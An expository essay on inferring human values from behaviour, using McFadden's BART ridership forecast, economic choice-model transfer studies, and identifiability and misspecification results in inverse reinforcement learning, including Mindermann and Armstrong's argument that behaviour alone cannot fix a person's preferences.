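A famous test of models of human choice came in the early 1970s, when the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would commute on BART, an electric rail system being built in the San Francisco area. He could survey commuters about their cars and buses, but nobody had yet travelled to work by BART.

McFadden's method, *discrete choice analysis*, sets β to 1 in the exponential (Boltzmann) rule that researchers later adopted for inferring rewards from behaviour. It replaces Q with a score V for each way of getting to work. V is a weighted sum of features such as cost, riding time and walking time, plus a constant for everything the survey does not measure.

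McFadden's co-author Kenneth Train gives the weights for one such model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The model was estimated from 771 commuters before BART opened. Each minute of walking lowers V by 0.0689 and each minute on board a bus lowers it by 0.0259, so a minute of walking counts as much as 2.7 minutes on board. Ten extra minutes of walking halve the odds of choosing the bus over driving. The model can also be used to calculate V for a BART trip, even though the data included none, because the trip is a new combination of features that already have weights, such as travel time and cost.

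In ACCESS Magazine (2002), McFadden recalled the result as a triumph. His team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

Train's paper makes this success look much less impressive. He used the pre-BART model to predict how a new sample of commuters would travel once BART was running, and compared the predictions with what they did. Then he repeated the comparison without the option of walking to a BART station, leaving out the four people who had chosen it. Adding up his figures for each type of transport gives the following shares, in per cent:

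| Way of getting to work | All options: predicted | All options: actual | Without walking to BART: predicted | Without walking to BART: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all the options included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were, which is closer to the official forecast than to the outcome. The last two columns match all eight figures in the table of forecasts and outcomes that McFadden published in 2002. It therefore looks as though the famous 6.3 per cent came from the pre-BART model only after Train had removed its worst mistake, which he could identify only because BART was already running. McFadden may have had another forecast in mind, but eight matching figures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

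The close match between 6.3 and 6.2 is also partly luck. If four people made up 0.63 per cent of the sample, it contained about 635 commuters, of whom around 40 took BART without walking to the station. With so few people in that group, the measured share could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower. An error of 5.5 points is too big to explain this way.

Most of the error was in the number of people walking to the station, which the model put at 7.5 per cent of commuters when the actual figure was 0.6 per cent. One possible cause Train examined was the exponential rule, which implies that a new option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion, so that BART would replace car journeys as readily as bus journeys. Dropping this assumption helped only a little, as two alternative models still overpredicted total public transport use by 22 and 35 per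 cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original. Another cause was bad data. The walking times to bus stops came from a simulated network based on plans for 1980, which had more bus lines and therefore shorter walks.

The remaining cause was the constant that represented all unmeasured factors. The team had no data on BART, so it assumed that walking to a BART station had the same constant as walking to a bus stop. A model fitted after BART opened gave a significantly lower constant for walking to BART. Something about this option made people less willing to choose it, and no survey of bus passengers could have revealed it. Train checked whether people minded the walk itself more, perhaps because car parks surrounded many of the stations, but found no significant difference.

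Unlike the faulty walking times, which were a mistake about the world, the faulty constant was a mistake about what people wanted. It resembles the example of the scorpion that had never appeared in the robot's house. McFadden acknowledged in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, having overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. He added that forecasters have since learned to ask people many more questions about hypothetical choices, which gives much better forecasts for new products.

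Rail forecasts of that period were usually too high. ACCESS Magazine reported that BART's own first forecast for 1975 was about double the actual ridership. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded American rail projects, in which forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65 per cent on average. These figures are weaker evidence about utilities, because a ridership forecast can also be wrong if it rests on wrong assumptions about routes or population, or if its makers want the railway built. McFadden attributed part of the official BART forecast to boosterism.

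### From one group of people to another

The BART example was one forecast in one city, but *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares methods across 44 groups of people, taken from 14 papers in experimental economics. The participants stated their *certainty equivalents* for simple lotteries, meaning the sure amount of money they considered as good as the gamble. Someone who is indifferent between $42 and a 50% chance of winning $100 has a certainty equivalent of $42.

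Two of the methods are economic theories with a few adjustable numbers. The version of *expected utility* used here has one, which sets how cautious a person is. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four, and allows for people weighing gains and losses differently and treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is. The other two methods are flexible learners that assume very little about how people choose. One is a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the lotteries into groups and predicts a fixed amount for each group.

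When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the flexible learners predicted better than the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. When the methods learned from one group and predicted another, the economic theories did better. Tuning the flexible learners more carefully on the first group made their predictions for the second group worse.

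One possible reason is that a random forest predicts by averaging amounts in its training data. Suppose the first group saw only prizes of up to $100 and the second group is offered a coin toss for $1,000. The forest will predict a value of $100 at most. An expected-utility formula that predicts a value of $42 for a toss for $100 will predict $420 for the toss for $1,000. This may be wrong, because people often become more cautious when more money is at stake, but it is a sensible guess.

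Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now predict bargaining outcomes, risky choices and people's future jobs and wages better than the classic economic models. The results from the 44 groups suggest that this advantage may not hold in a different population. They are weaker evidence about models trained on much broader data. A random forest trained on one group of participants is very different from the model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, call a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model intended for many tasks.

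A learner can also combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* does this for the prices of financial options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. It first trains a network on artificial data generated by an economic model, then adjusts the network using real data. The resulting network predicts substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained on real data alone. This is only indirect evidence about learning an individual's values, because market prices are not the choices of one person.

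### Does the structure have to be right?

In these tests, learned models of physics and of human choice seem to extrapolate similarly. Kang and colleagues' networks failed even on the simple case of a ball moving at constant speed. The random forests failed in much the same way on lotteries, fitting familiar cases slightly better than the theories did and unfamiliar ones worse. In both fields, the methods that extrapolated best used a formula that people had mostly supplied. The learner in the falling-ball example needed only a handful of drops because someone had already given it the equation.

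This weakens one version of the claim that utilities extrapolate worse than physics. If an AI's world model is a network trained only on video, it may be as unreliable outside its training data as a learned utility function. But an AI can read Newton's law in a textbook, or run a simulator that engineers have already checked, instead of rediscovering physics itself. It then only has to measure the masses.

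There is no equivalent textbook for utilities. Expected utility and prospect theory are not the true law of human choice, since learners with fewer assumptions predicted better within almost every group. Both theories still transferred well, so a wrong formula can be useful in new situations. How useful it is depends on what is new. When the participants or prizes change, the same few numbers can still describe the lotteries. Walking to a BART station involved something the formula left out, and the prediction for it was twelve times too high.

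Newton's law also leaves things out, so a probe with a leaking fuel tank would stray from its predicted course. But physicists know a great deal about what else can push on a probe, whereas Train could not say what was putting people off. Physics seems to have the advantage in these examples because people have already found good structure for it and know roughly where that structure stops working. If someone found equally good structure for human values, much of that advantage would disappear.

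### Predicting a choice is not the same as knowing a utility

The tests of human choice also make value learning look better than it is, because they only score predictions of what people do. As in the house with the faulty boiler, we can predict accurately what a person will do and still not know what would be good for them.

In McFadden's example, drivers are more sensitive to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as wear on their car. A model of commuting therefore predicts better if it gives a dollar of parking more weight than a dollar of depreciation. If an AI read these weights as utilities, it would conclude that the driver really minds losing a dollar to parking more than losing a dollar of the car's value. It might then choose a longer route that avoids a $2 parking charge but adds $3 in wear. The driver would probably have chosen that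 route too, but would still be a dollar worse off.

Prospect theory raises the same difficulty with risk. Suppose it predicts a man's choices perfectly if it assumes that he values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were 9 per cent. He will then pay up to $9 for a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, although such tickets return $1 on average. An AI that manages his money should refuse to buy the ticket at $8 if he is misjudging the odds, but should buy it if he enjoys having a small chance of winning. The theory predicts the same choices either way, so testing its predictions, in his own group or any other, cannot show whether the AI should buy the ticket.

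## What can behaviour reveal about states nobody has reached?

A learner that watched the owner for ever, and knew exactly how the owner chooses, might still be unable to work out what the owner values. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. To study this question on its own, assume for now that the behavioural model is correct. (Without that assumption there is a further ambiguity, because an odd choice may come from odd values or from a mistake.)

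Ng and Russell described the basic problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of these is zero everywhere, because every action is optimal for a person who values all outcomes equally. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) add that no amount of further observation can rule this function out if the learner assumes only that the person acts optimally. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives the learner a way to choose, but the data support the other candidates equally well.

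The Boltzmann rule rules out the zero function, because an owner who valued all results equally would choose at random. More generally, the learner can infer how much worse an option was from how often the person chose it by mistake. Other ambiguities remain.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to alter a reward function without changing which policies are optimal:

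R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for getting from state s to state s′ by action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Φ gives every state a number called its potential, which must be 0 in states that end the task and can be anything elsewhere. The additions cancel along any route, because whatever a person gains on entering a state they lose on leaving it.

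In the robot's room, the three steps of the straight route scored −5 (on to the rug), −1 (off it) and 9 (on to the charger). If we ignore discounting and give the rug a potential of 100 and every other square 0, the steps score 95, −101 and 9. The straight route still totals 3 and the detour 5, so an owner with either reward function would steer the same way and make the same mistakes equally often.

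In this form the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so a robot that planned with R′ in a rearranged room would do just as well as with R. But many learners use a simpler reward function that depends only on the state and the action. Such a learner could settle on a score of 95 for "forward from the starting square", because in training that step always led on to the rug. If a box then blocked the way, the robot would keep pushing against it, because each push would still score 95 and the robot would never reach the rug, where the 101 would be deducted.

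Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves. They use a close variant of the Boltzmann rule, in which the person gets a small bonus for keeping their choices varied. A room with 100 squares and four possible actions has 400 scores to find, one for each action on each square. Unlimited watching reveals the probability of each action on each square, but the four probabilities on a square must add up to 1, so it gives only 300 independent facts and leaves 100 numbers free. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can assign any total future reward to each square, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour.

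With unlimited data from familiar states, the same observations determine the world model P, because the observed frequency of each transition converges on its true probability. But they leave one free number per state in the reward function, even though the learner hasn't had to extrapolate. Whether this ambiguity does any harm depends on how the learner uses the reward function.

### When the odds change

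Ambiguity about the reward function does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same plan. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that most common kinds of data meet this condition as long as the environment stays the same. They also prove that many kinds fall far short of it when the environment changes.

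Suppose an action leads to state s₁ or state s₂ with probability 0.5 each, and the reward depends on which state results. The owner has to decide before knowing which it will be.

| Reward function | Reward if s₁ | Reward if s₂ | Average at 50:50 | Average at 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned | 11 | −9 | 1 | 9 |

Both functions average 1 in training, so they predict the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for this kind of change, which moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. If s₁ later becomes 90 per cent likely, the learned average rises to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−9) = 9, while the true average stays at 1. If the robot could instead do something worth 5 for certain, it should always choose that. With the learned function, it chooses the 5 at 50:50, but at 90:10 it takes the gamble and loses 4 points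 of true value on average.

A good world model doesn't prevent this mistake. The robot makes it only after noticing that the odds have changed. If it still believed they were 50:50, it would take the 5.

The learned average could have been any number. To get an average of L at the new odds, the two rewards x and y have to satisfy two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = L

For L = 1,000 the solution is x = 1,249.75 and y = −1,247.75. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues extends this to every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed. Whatever average reward we choose for each of them, some reward function produces those averages in the new environment and still fits the training data perfectly. The two equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The theorem covers any data that depend on rewards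 only through Q, the total reward to come after an action, including demonstrations by people who choose optimally or follow the Boltzmann rule.

The theorem shows that such reward functions exist, but a learner need not choose one of them. A learner designed to favour small rewards would choose (1, 1) over (1,249.75, −1,247.75). The theorem applies to even the slightest change in the odds because it sets no limit on the size of rewards. If the odds moved only to 51:49, a learned average of 9 would require rewards of 401 and −399. When rewards are bounded, the possible overestimate grows with the size of the change. A learner restricted to rewards between −10 and 10 could overestimate the action by at most 0.18 points at 51:49, but by up to 7.2 at 90:10.

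Comparisons can avoid the problem, because the learner can ask about the results themselves. If the owner compares a run that ended in s₁ with one that ended in s₂, (1, 1) implies a 50 per cent chance of preferring the first, and (11, −9) implies near certainty. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur in the training environment. Their proof requires the owner's mistakes to follow the exponential rule exactly, with a known β. An owner who never made mistakes would reveal less, perhaps only which results are better and not by how much. As the thermostat example showed, a learner needs to know how much better one result is than another when it weighs risks.

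### The branch that nobody demonstrated

The cases so far have involved new odds but familiar states. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from people. In one of them, InitShift, the learner has to choose between states that no demonstration reached.

The environment is a tree. From the top, a player goes left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves, which are worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the top and goes right both times to collect the 2. The learner starts one level down, on the left branch, and has to choose between the 1 and the −1. It can infer from the expert's behaviour that neither of these leaves is worth more than the one the expert chose, but not which of the two is worth more.

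Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times. Only the one that learned from comparisons succeeded, and all those that learned from demonstrations failed. Among the failures, algorithms that scored only states did about as well as random choice, while those that scored both states and actions did worse. The expert had only ever gone right, so the algorithms that scored actions tended to learn that going right is good, but on the left branch going right leads to the −1.

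That algorithm generated its own runs from the new starting point, visited both leaves and received a verdict on them, so it didn't extrapolate to them any better than the others did. The researchers computed the verdict from the true reward function instead of asking a person. In another of their tests, the only reward comes after ten correct two-way choices in a row. The comparison learner did worse there than the learners with demonstrations, because it rarely found the right route and so had little to ask about. How a learner should choose what to show is a separate problem from learning from the comparisons. Comparisons also cover only the states that a learner can show to somebody, and some states, such as an accident at a chemical plant, are too harmful to cause just to find out how much people would mind.

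Demonstrations give some information about states the expert could have reached but didn't. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person always acts optimally, the rewards in such states can vary greatly but can't be high enough to make going there worthwhile. The person's behaviour therefore sets an upper limit on the value of an avoided state, but no lower limit. If the owner could take the robot down to the cellar and never does, the cellar can't be worth the trip, but it could be anything from slightly dull to dangerous.

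In theory, the Boltzmann rule supplies the floor, because the owner would occasionally go down to the cellar by mistake, and the frequency of these mistakes would show how bad the cellar is. In practice, the learner would wait a long time, since with β = 1 the owner would choose an option 20 points worse than its alternative only about once in 485 million decisions. The results about unlimited data are therefore least useful for disasters, where a learner most needs to know how bad a state is.

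### Watching people in more than one environment

A woman walks through a park to a café every morning. She may like the park, the coffee or both. If the café moves to the other side of town, her new route will show which. Several positive results use this idea.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also care somewhat about a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one of their mazes, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare. They distinguish ambiguity that more experiments can remove from ambiguity about units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment,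 so the learner doesn't need to know which version is "true".

Their strongest result assumes an experimenter who can set the probabilities of moving between states at will. The experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of states to live in, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Because each experiment reveals what the agent would do in every state, about 27 experiments would determine the rewards of 1,000 states to within 1 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest.

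Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume a learner has this much power. They also tested an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best single maze left an error of more than 5 points on at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh take the same approach with the explicit aim of generalising to new tasks.

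Cao and colleagues prove that observations from two environments can be enough to fix the reward function up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way. In the room with 100 squares, the learner has 400 equations linking 200 unknown totals, one total per square in each environment. The two sets of observations can also differ in the discount factor, since an impatient woman would walk through the park only if she liked the park. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same condition for data from several experts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method can fail. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same function, the learner can't tell the original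 reward from the shaped one.

To separate x from y in the gamble between s₁ and s₂, the learner must observe the owner at different odds. At 90:10, for example, it would know both averages and could solve for x and y. Observing a more impatient owner wouldn't help, because that owner would face the same 50:50 odds. Odds of 51:49 would work in theory, but any error in measuring the second average would be multiplied by 100 in the estimate of x − y, so an error of 0.1 would become 10. At 90:10 it would become 0.25. Cao and colleagues give a general version of this warning.

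These results also depend on the reward function being the same in both sets of observations. Cao and colleagues further assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the noise level. If the observations come from two people, the learner must assume that they value the same things and differ only in patience or circumstances. Observing one person in two environments is safer, although a large enough change in circumstances may change what that person wants.

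### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach restricts the reward function to depend only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial IRL in 2018 and gave conditions under which a learner can recover such a function. Cao and colleagues later generalised that result. Under this restriction, the robot can't earn 95 for pushing against a box, because the function doesn't score actions.

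The restriction removes much of the ambiguity because shaping now has to add the same amount whichever action the person takes. The next state must therefore have the same average potential for every available action. If the robot can stay where it is or move to any neighbouring square, each square must have the same potential as its neighbours. All the potentials are then equal, and the reward function is fixed up to a constant.

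Small changes to the room can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose the robot has to move at every step. If we colour the squares like a chessboard, it always alternates between black and white, and the learner can't rule out a bonus on black squares that is cancelled by a penalty on white ones. Chance events can also create ambiguity. If every action that can lead to s₁ or s₂ is equally likely to lead to either, and the owner has the same options afterwards, the owner could love one and hate the other without behaving any differently. Skalse and colleagues point out that S′-redistribution in the strict sense is impossible when rewards can't depend on the next state, but the learner in this example still wouldn't know which state to favour if the odds changed.

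The restriction may also be false. An owner may care whether the robot carried a vase across the room or dragged it, even if the vase ends up undamaged in the same place. A designer can add "dragged" to the description of the state, but only if they think of it.

### States that no environment contains

All these positive results help when familiar states have new probabilities or new routes between them. They can also help with states a person could have reached but avoided, if another environment gives the person a reason to go there. For example, a homeowner's behaviour in a second house that had scorpions would soon reveal how they feel about scorpions.

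Behaviour can't identify the rewards of states that lie outside every environment the learner observes. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the reward of a state the person can't reach, because the person never acts there. Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter doesn't overcome this limit, because the experimenter works with a fixed list of states and can put the agent in any of them. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help either, since the algorithms that did so in InitShift still had to guess.

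A world model that only counts transitions likewise can't predict what follows from a state it has never recorded. Without further assumptions, the data constrain neither utilities nor physics outside the support, so identifiability theory doesn't show that utilities extrapolate worse there. It does establish an asymmetry inside the support, where observation is enough to learn the physics but not the rewards.

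To assign rewards to states nobody has reached, a learner has to assume some structure. McFadden's team did this when they scored BART trips with weights estimated from car and bus journeys. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that when the reachable states in a new environment are very different from those in the old one, the rewards a learner assigns there will depend mostly on its built-in assumptions.

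## What goes wrong when the assumed model of human choice is false?

The identifiability results assumed that the learner knows exactly how people turn values into choices. In practice, nobody does. The Boltzmann rule implies, for example, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but a procrastinator can make the same serious mistake every week. A learner's model is *misspecified* if none of its hypotheses is true, and then even unlimited data can't lead the learner to the truth.

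Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. If the true relationship is y = x² and the data run from x = 0 to x = 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. It is never off by more than 1/6 in that range, but at x = 10 it predicts 9.8 when the true value is 100. Data from x = 2 to x = 3 would give a very different line. Collecting more points doesn't help, which distinguishes this error from overfitting, where a model fits the noise in a small dataset.

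The learner that ignored air resistance also had a misspecified model, so the problem isn't unique to values. But anyone can measure how far a ball has fallen, whereas utility is a *latent variable*, which the model places between people's circumstances and their choices and which never appears in the data. Steinhardt points out that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't guarantee that it represents people's utility.

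### Cold drinks on warm days

One of his examples is a learner that studies which drinks people buy without knowing the temperature outside. Some invented numbers show what happens. On warm days every customer values a cold drink 2 points more than a hot one, and on cool days 2 points less. The learner has sales from two kiosks, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each, and gets the following results:

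| Kiosk | Sales made on warm days | Customers choosing cold | Inferred advantage of cold drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the lake | 90% | 80% | 1.4 points |
| At the station | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The learner has attributed an effect of the weather to the lake. It has also inferred that people at the station don't care what they drink, although each of them has a 2-point preference. Its predictions are still accurate as long as the mix of warm and cool days stays the same.

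Then the lake kiosk stays open for the winter. The model predicts that 80 per cent of customers will choose cold drinks, but only 12 per cent do. Unsold stock would soon expose that mistake. The mistake about the station is harder to notice. An assistant relying on the model would treat running out of hot drinks in January as harmless, and customers who bought cold drinks because nothing else was left would seem to confirm the model.

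Steinhardt suggests a stricter standard, under which an inferred utility function is good only if it predicts choices in many situations, including hypothetical ones. Every feature of the function that could affect some action would then have to be correct. He admits it is less clear how to train a model to meet this standard, since nobody observes what people would have done in the hypothetical situations. A commenter on his essay objects that a capable AI would notice that a straight line fits badly and try a curve, just as a good analyst of the kiosks would think of the weather.

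### One behaviour, many sets of values

That objection works when the wrong model also predicts badly. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a model can predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what the person wants. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. They assume, in the learner's favor, that it already knows all of π, and ask which pairs of p and R could have produced it.

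The answer is that R could be anything, because for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into π. Take a man who sets his alarm for six, presses the snooze button until half past and misses his train. Here are five ways to split his behaviour:

| Split | Planner | Reward function | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Gives too much weight to the next ten minutes | He wants to catch the train | Get him out of bed |
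| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Let him sleep |
| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Stop him doing whatever he would choose |
| No preferences | Does what he does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Reasonable, reversed | Acts as the first planner would with the opposite reward | He wants to miss the train | Make him miss it |

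All five splits predict the same behavior from the man in every situation, so observing him in a new setting can't distinguish them. By contrast, when the café moved across town, the woman's new route showed whether she liked the park or the coffee.

The paper also borrows a theorem showing that, whatever policy an AI in this position follows, some reward function would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if waking the man is worth either 1 or −1 and letting him sleep is worth the opposite, a wrong choice loses 2 points compared with the right one. An AI that tosses a coin loses 1 point on average in either case, and without more information it can't guarantee anything better.

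Learners usually escape results like this by preferring simple hypotheses. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work here, measuring simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity):

1. A short program can apply p to R and get π. No pair that fits the behaviour can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Short programs can also turn π into the rational, anti-rational and no-preference splits. For the rational one, the program gives a score of 1 to any action that matches π and then picks the action with the highest score. These three splits are therefore about as simple as any split can be.
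3. Reversing a split takes two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the reasonable one.

The reasonable split is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it contains information that π does not, namely how far each choice departs from what the person really wants. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable split would have to quantify each of these effects. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The paper presents this last step as a conjecture, and the first three steps assume a sensible programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable split had the shortest description, but only if they already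 knew the split.

Penalising complexity more in the planner than in the reward function, or the reverse, doesn't obviously help. Armstrong notes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the complexity can move between the two. A learner that mainly penalised complex reward functions would favour one that is zero everywhere, which means the human has no preferences. A learner that mainly penalised complex planners would favour perfect rationality. In a note to the post, an editor cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other ways of favouring simple models, but suspects that those would fail too.

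### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't deduce from observation. One example is that people rarely do the worst thing available. Another is that if the man curses himself on the platform, the snoozing was a mistake. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never imply what ought to be. They also note that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so people must already share many such assumptions.

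A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the problem was fairly easy. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational and reversed splits imply that he wanted to stab himself, so a learner could discard them from this one example. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function is easy, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Anyone who supplied enough examples to exclude them all would have specified the right one by hand. The commenter still expected a few natural constraints and a reasonably large dataset to solve much of the problem.

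The sandwich example doesn't refute the theorem, because the anti-rational split predicts the sandwich too. We can rule out that split because we know people don't want to be stabbed, and the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions of this kind. The commenter is right that such assumptions are easy to find, but another participant in the discussion worried that they might be false in ways that matter. For example, a learner might assume that people's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. If people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, the learner might then infer that they want that future.

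Labelled examples might also supply the assumptions without a formal account of planners. A learner could first build a model that predicts people well, then form a concept of wanting from thousands of cases in which someone has marked what a person wanted and what was a slip. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it only rules out learning values from behaviour alone, and labels are extra information. But the theorem leaves open how far the added assumptions extend, and the labels would come from familiar life. A learner might infer from them that oversleeping is usually a mistake, but they wouldn't settle whether it would be a mistake to take a drug that made every temperature pleasant.

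### When the model is only slightly wrong

Every learner makes some assumptions about how people choose, and wrong ones can lead it to infer the wrong rewards. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew each bias with one that always assumed the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves, some of which made rewards easier to infer. In one case, a simulated person who looked no more than four steps ahead headed for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the reward at the top was too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner treated this as evidence that the bottom reward wasn't much worse than the top one.

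Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what guarantees hold when a learner's model of human choice is only slightly wrong. They measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions by comparing how the two rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

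A wrong β is harmless by this measure. Assuming twice the correct value only halves the inferred rewards, which doesn't change how they rank policies. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the probabilities of moving between states, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

A 1 per cent error in the assumed discount factor can reverse a decision when two large rewards nearly cancel out. Suppose a woman gets 1,000 points of pleasure from a holiday, loses 1,005 points when she pays for it a week later, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per week. The holiday is worth 1,000 − 0.99 × 1,005, or about 5 points, so she nearly always goes. A learner that is given the correct value for the pleasure but assumes a factor of 0.98 has to account for the same 5 points, so it infers that she loses 1,015 points when she pays. If somebody later corrects the factor to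 0.99 but keeps the inferred rewards, the holiday's calculated value falls to about −5 points and her assistant cancels it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking under any *continuous* behavioural model, meaning one in which a small enough change in the rewards changes behaviour only slightly. For example, under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

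Getting the tea drinker's preference wrong would leave her only 0.01 points worse off, so a distance of 1 overstates the error here. But a nearly even split doesn't always mean that the choice matters little. If she were choosing between two pension funds she didn't understand, she might pick each about half the time even though one would make her much better off.

### When small errors stay small

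Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. But this person would have to depart from the assumed model at precisely the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

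Their main result puts a limit on the error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

θ is the number, or list of numbers, that describes the reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the person's actual choices with the choices the model predicts, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence in a choice distinguishes one θ from another. Halving D halves the limit, so better models of people guarantee better inferences.

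The result requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, making chocolate better should never turn a chocolate lover towards vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple grid that violates the condition, in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

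The limit can also be very loose. In the Bradley–Terry model of a choice between two options, θ is how much better the first option is. If θ can range from −1 to 1, 2/c is about 10. If the range is −5 to 5, 2/c is about 300, and for −20 to 20 it is nearly a billion. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strong preferences, such as the wish to avoid a disaster.

The learner did better in experiments than these figures suggest. In one set, a simulated person moved around a grid where 30 per cent of steps went in an unintended direction. The person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of an unintended step, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. Its error grew as the person's behaviour moved further from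 the assumed model, but less than proportionally.

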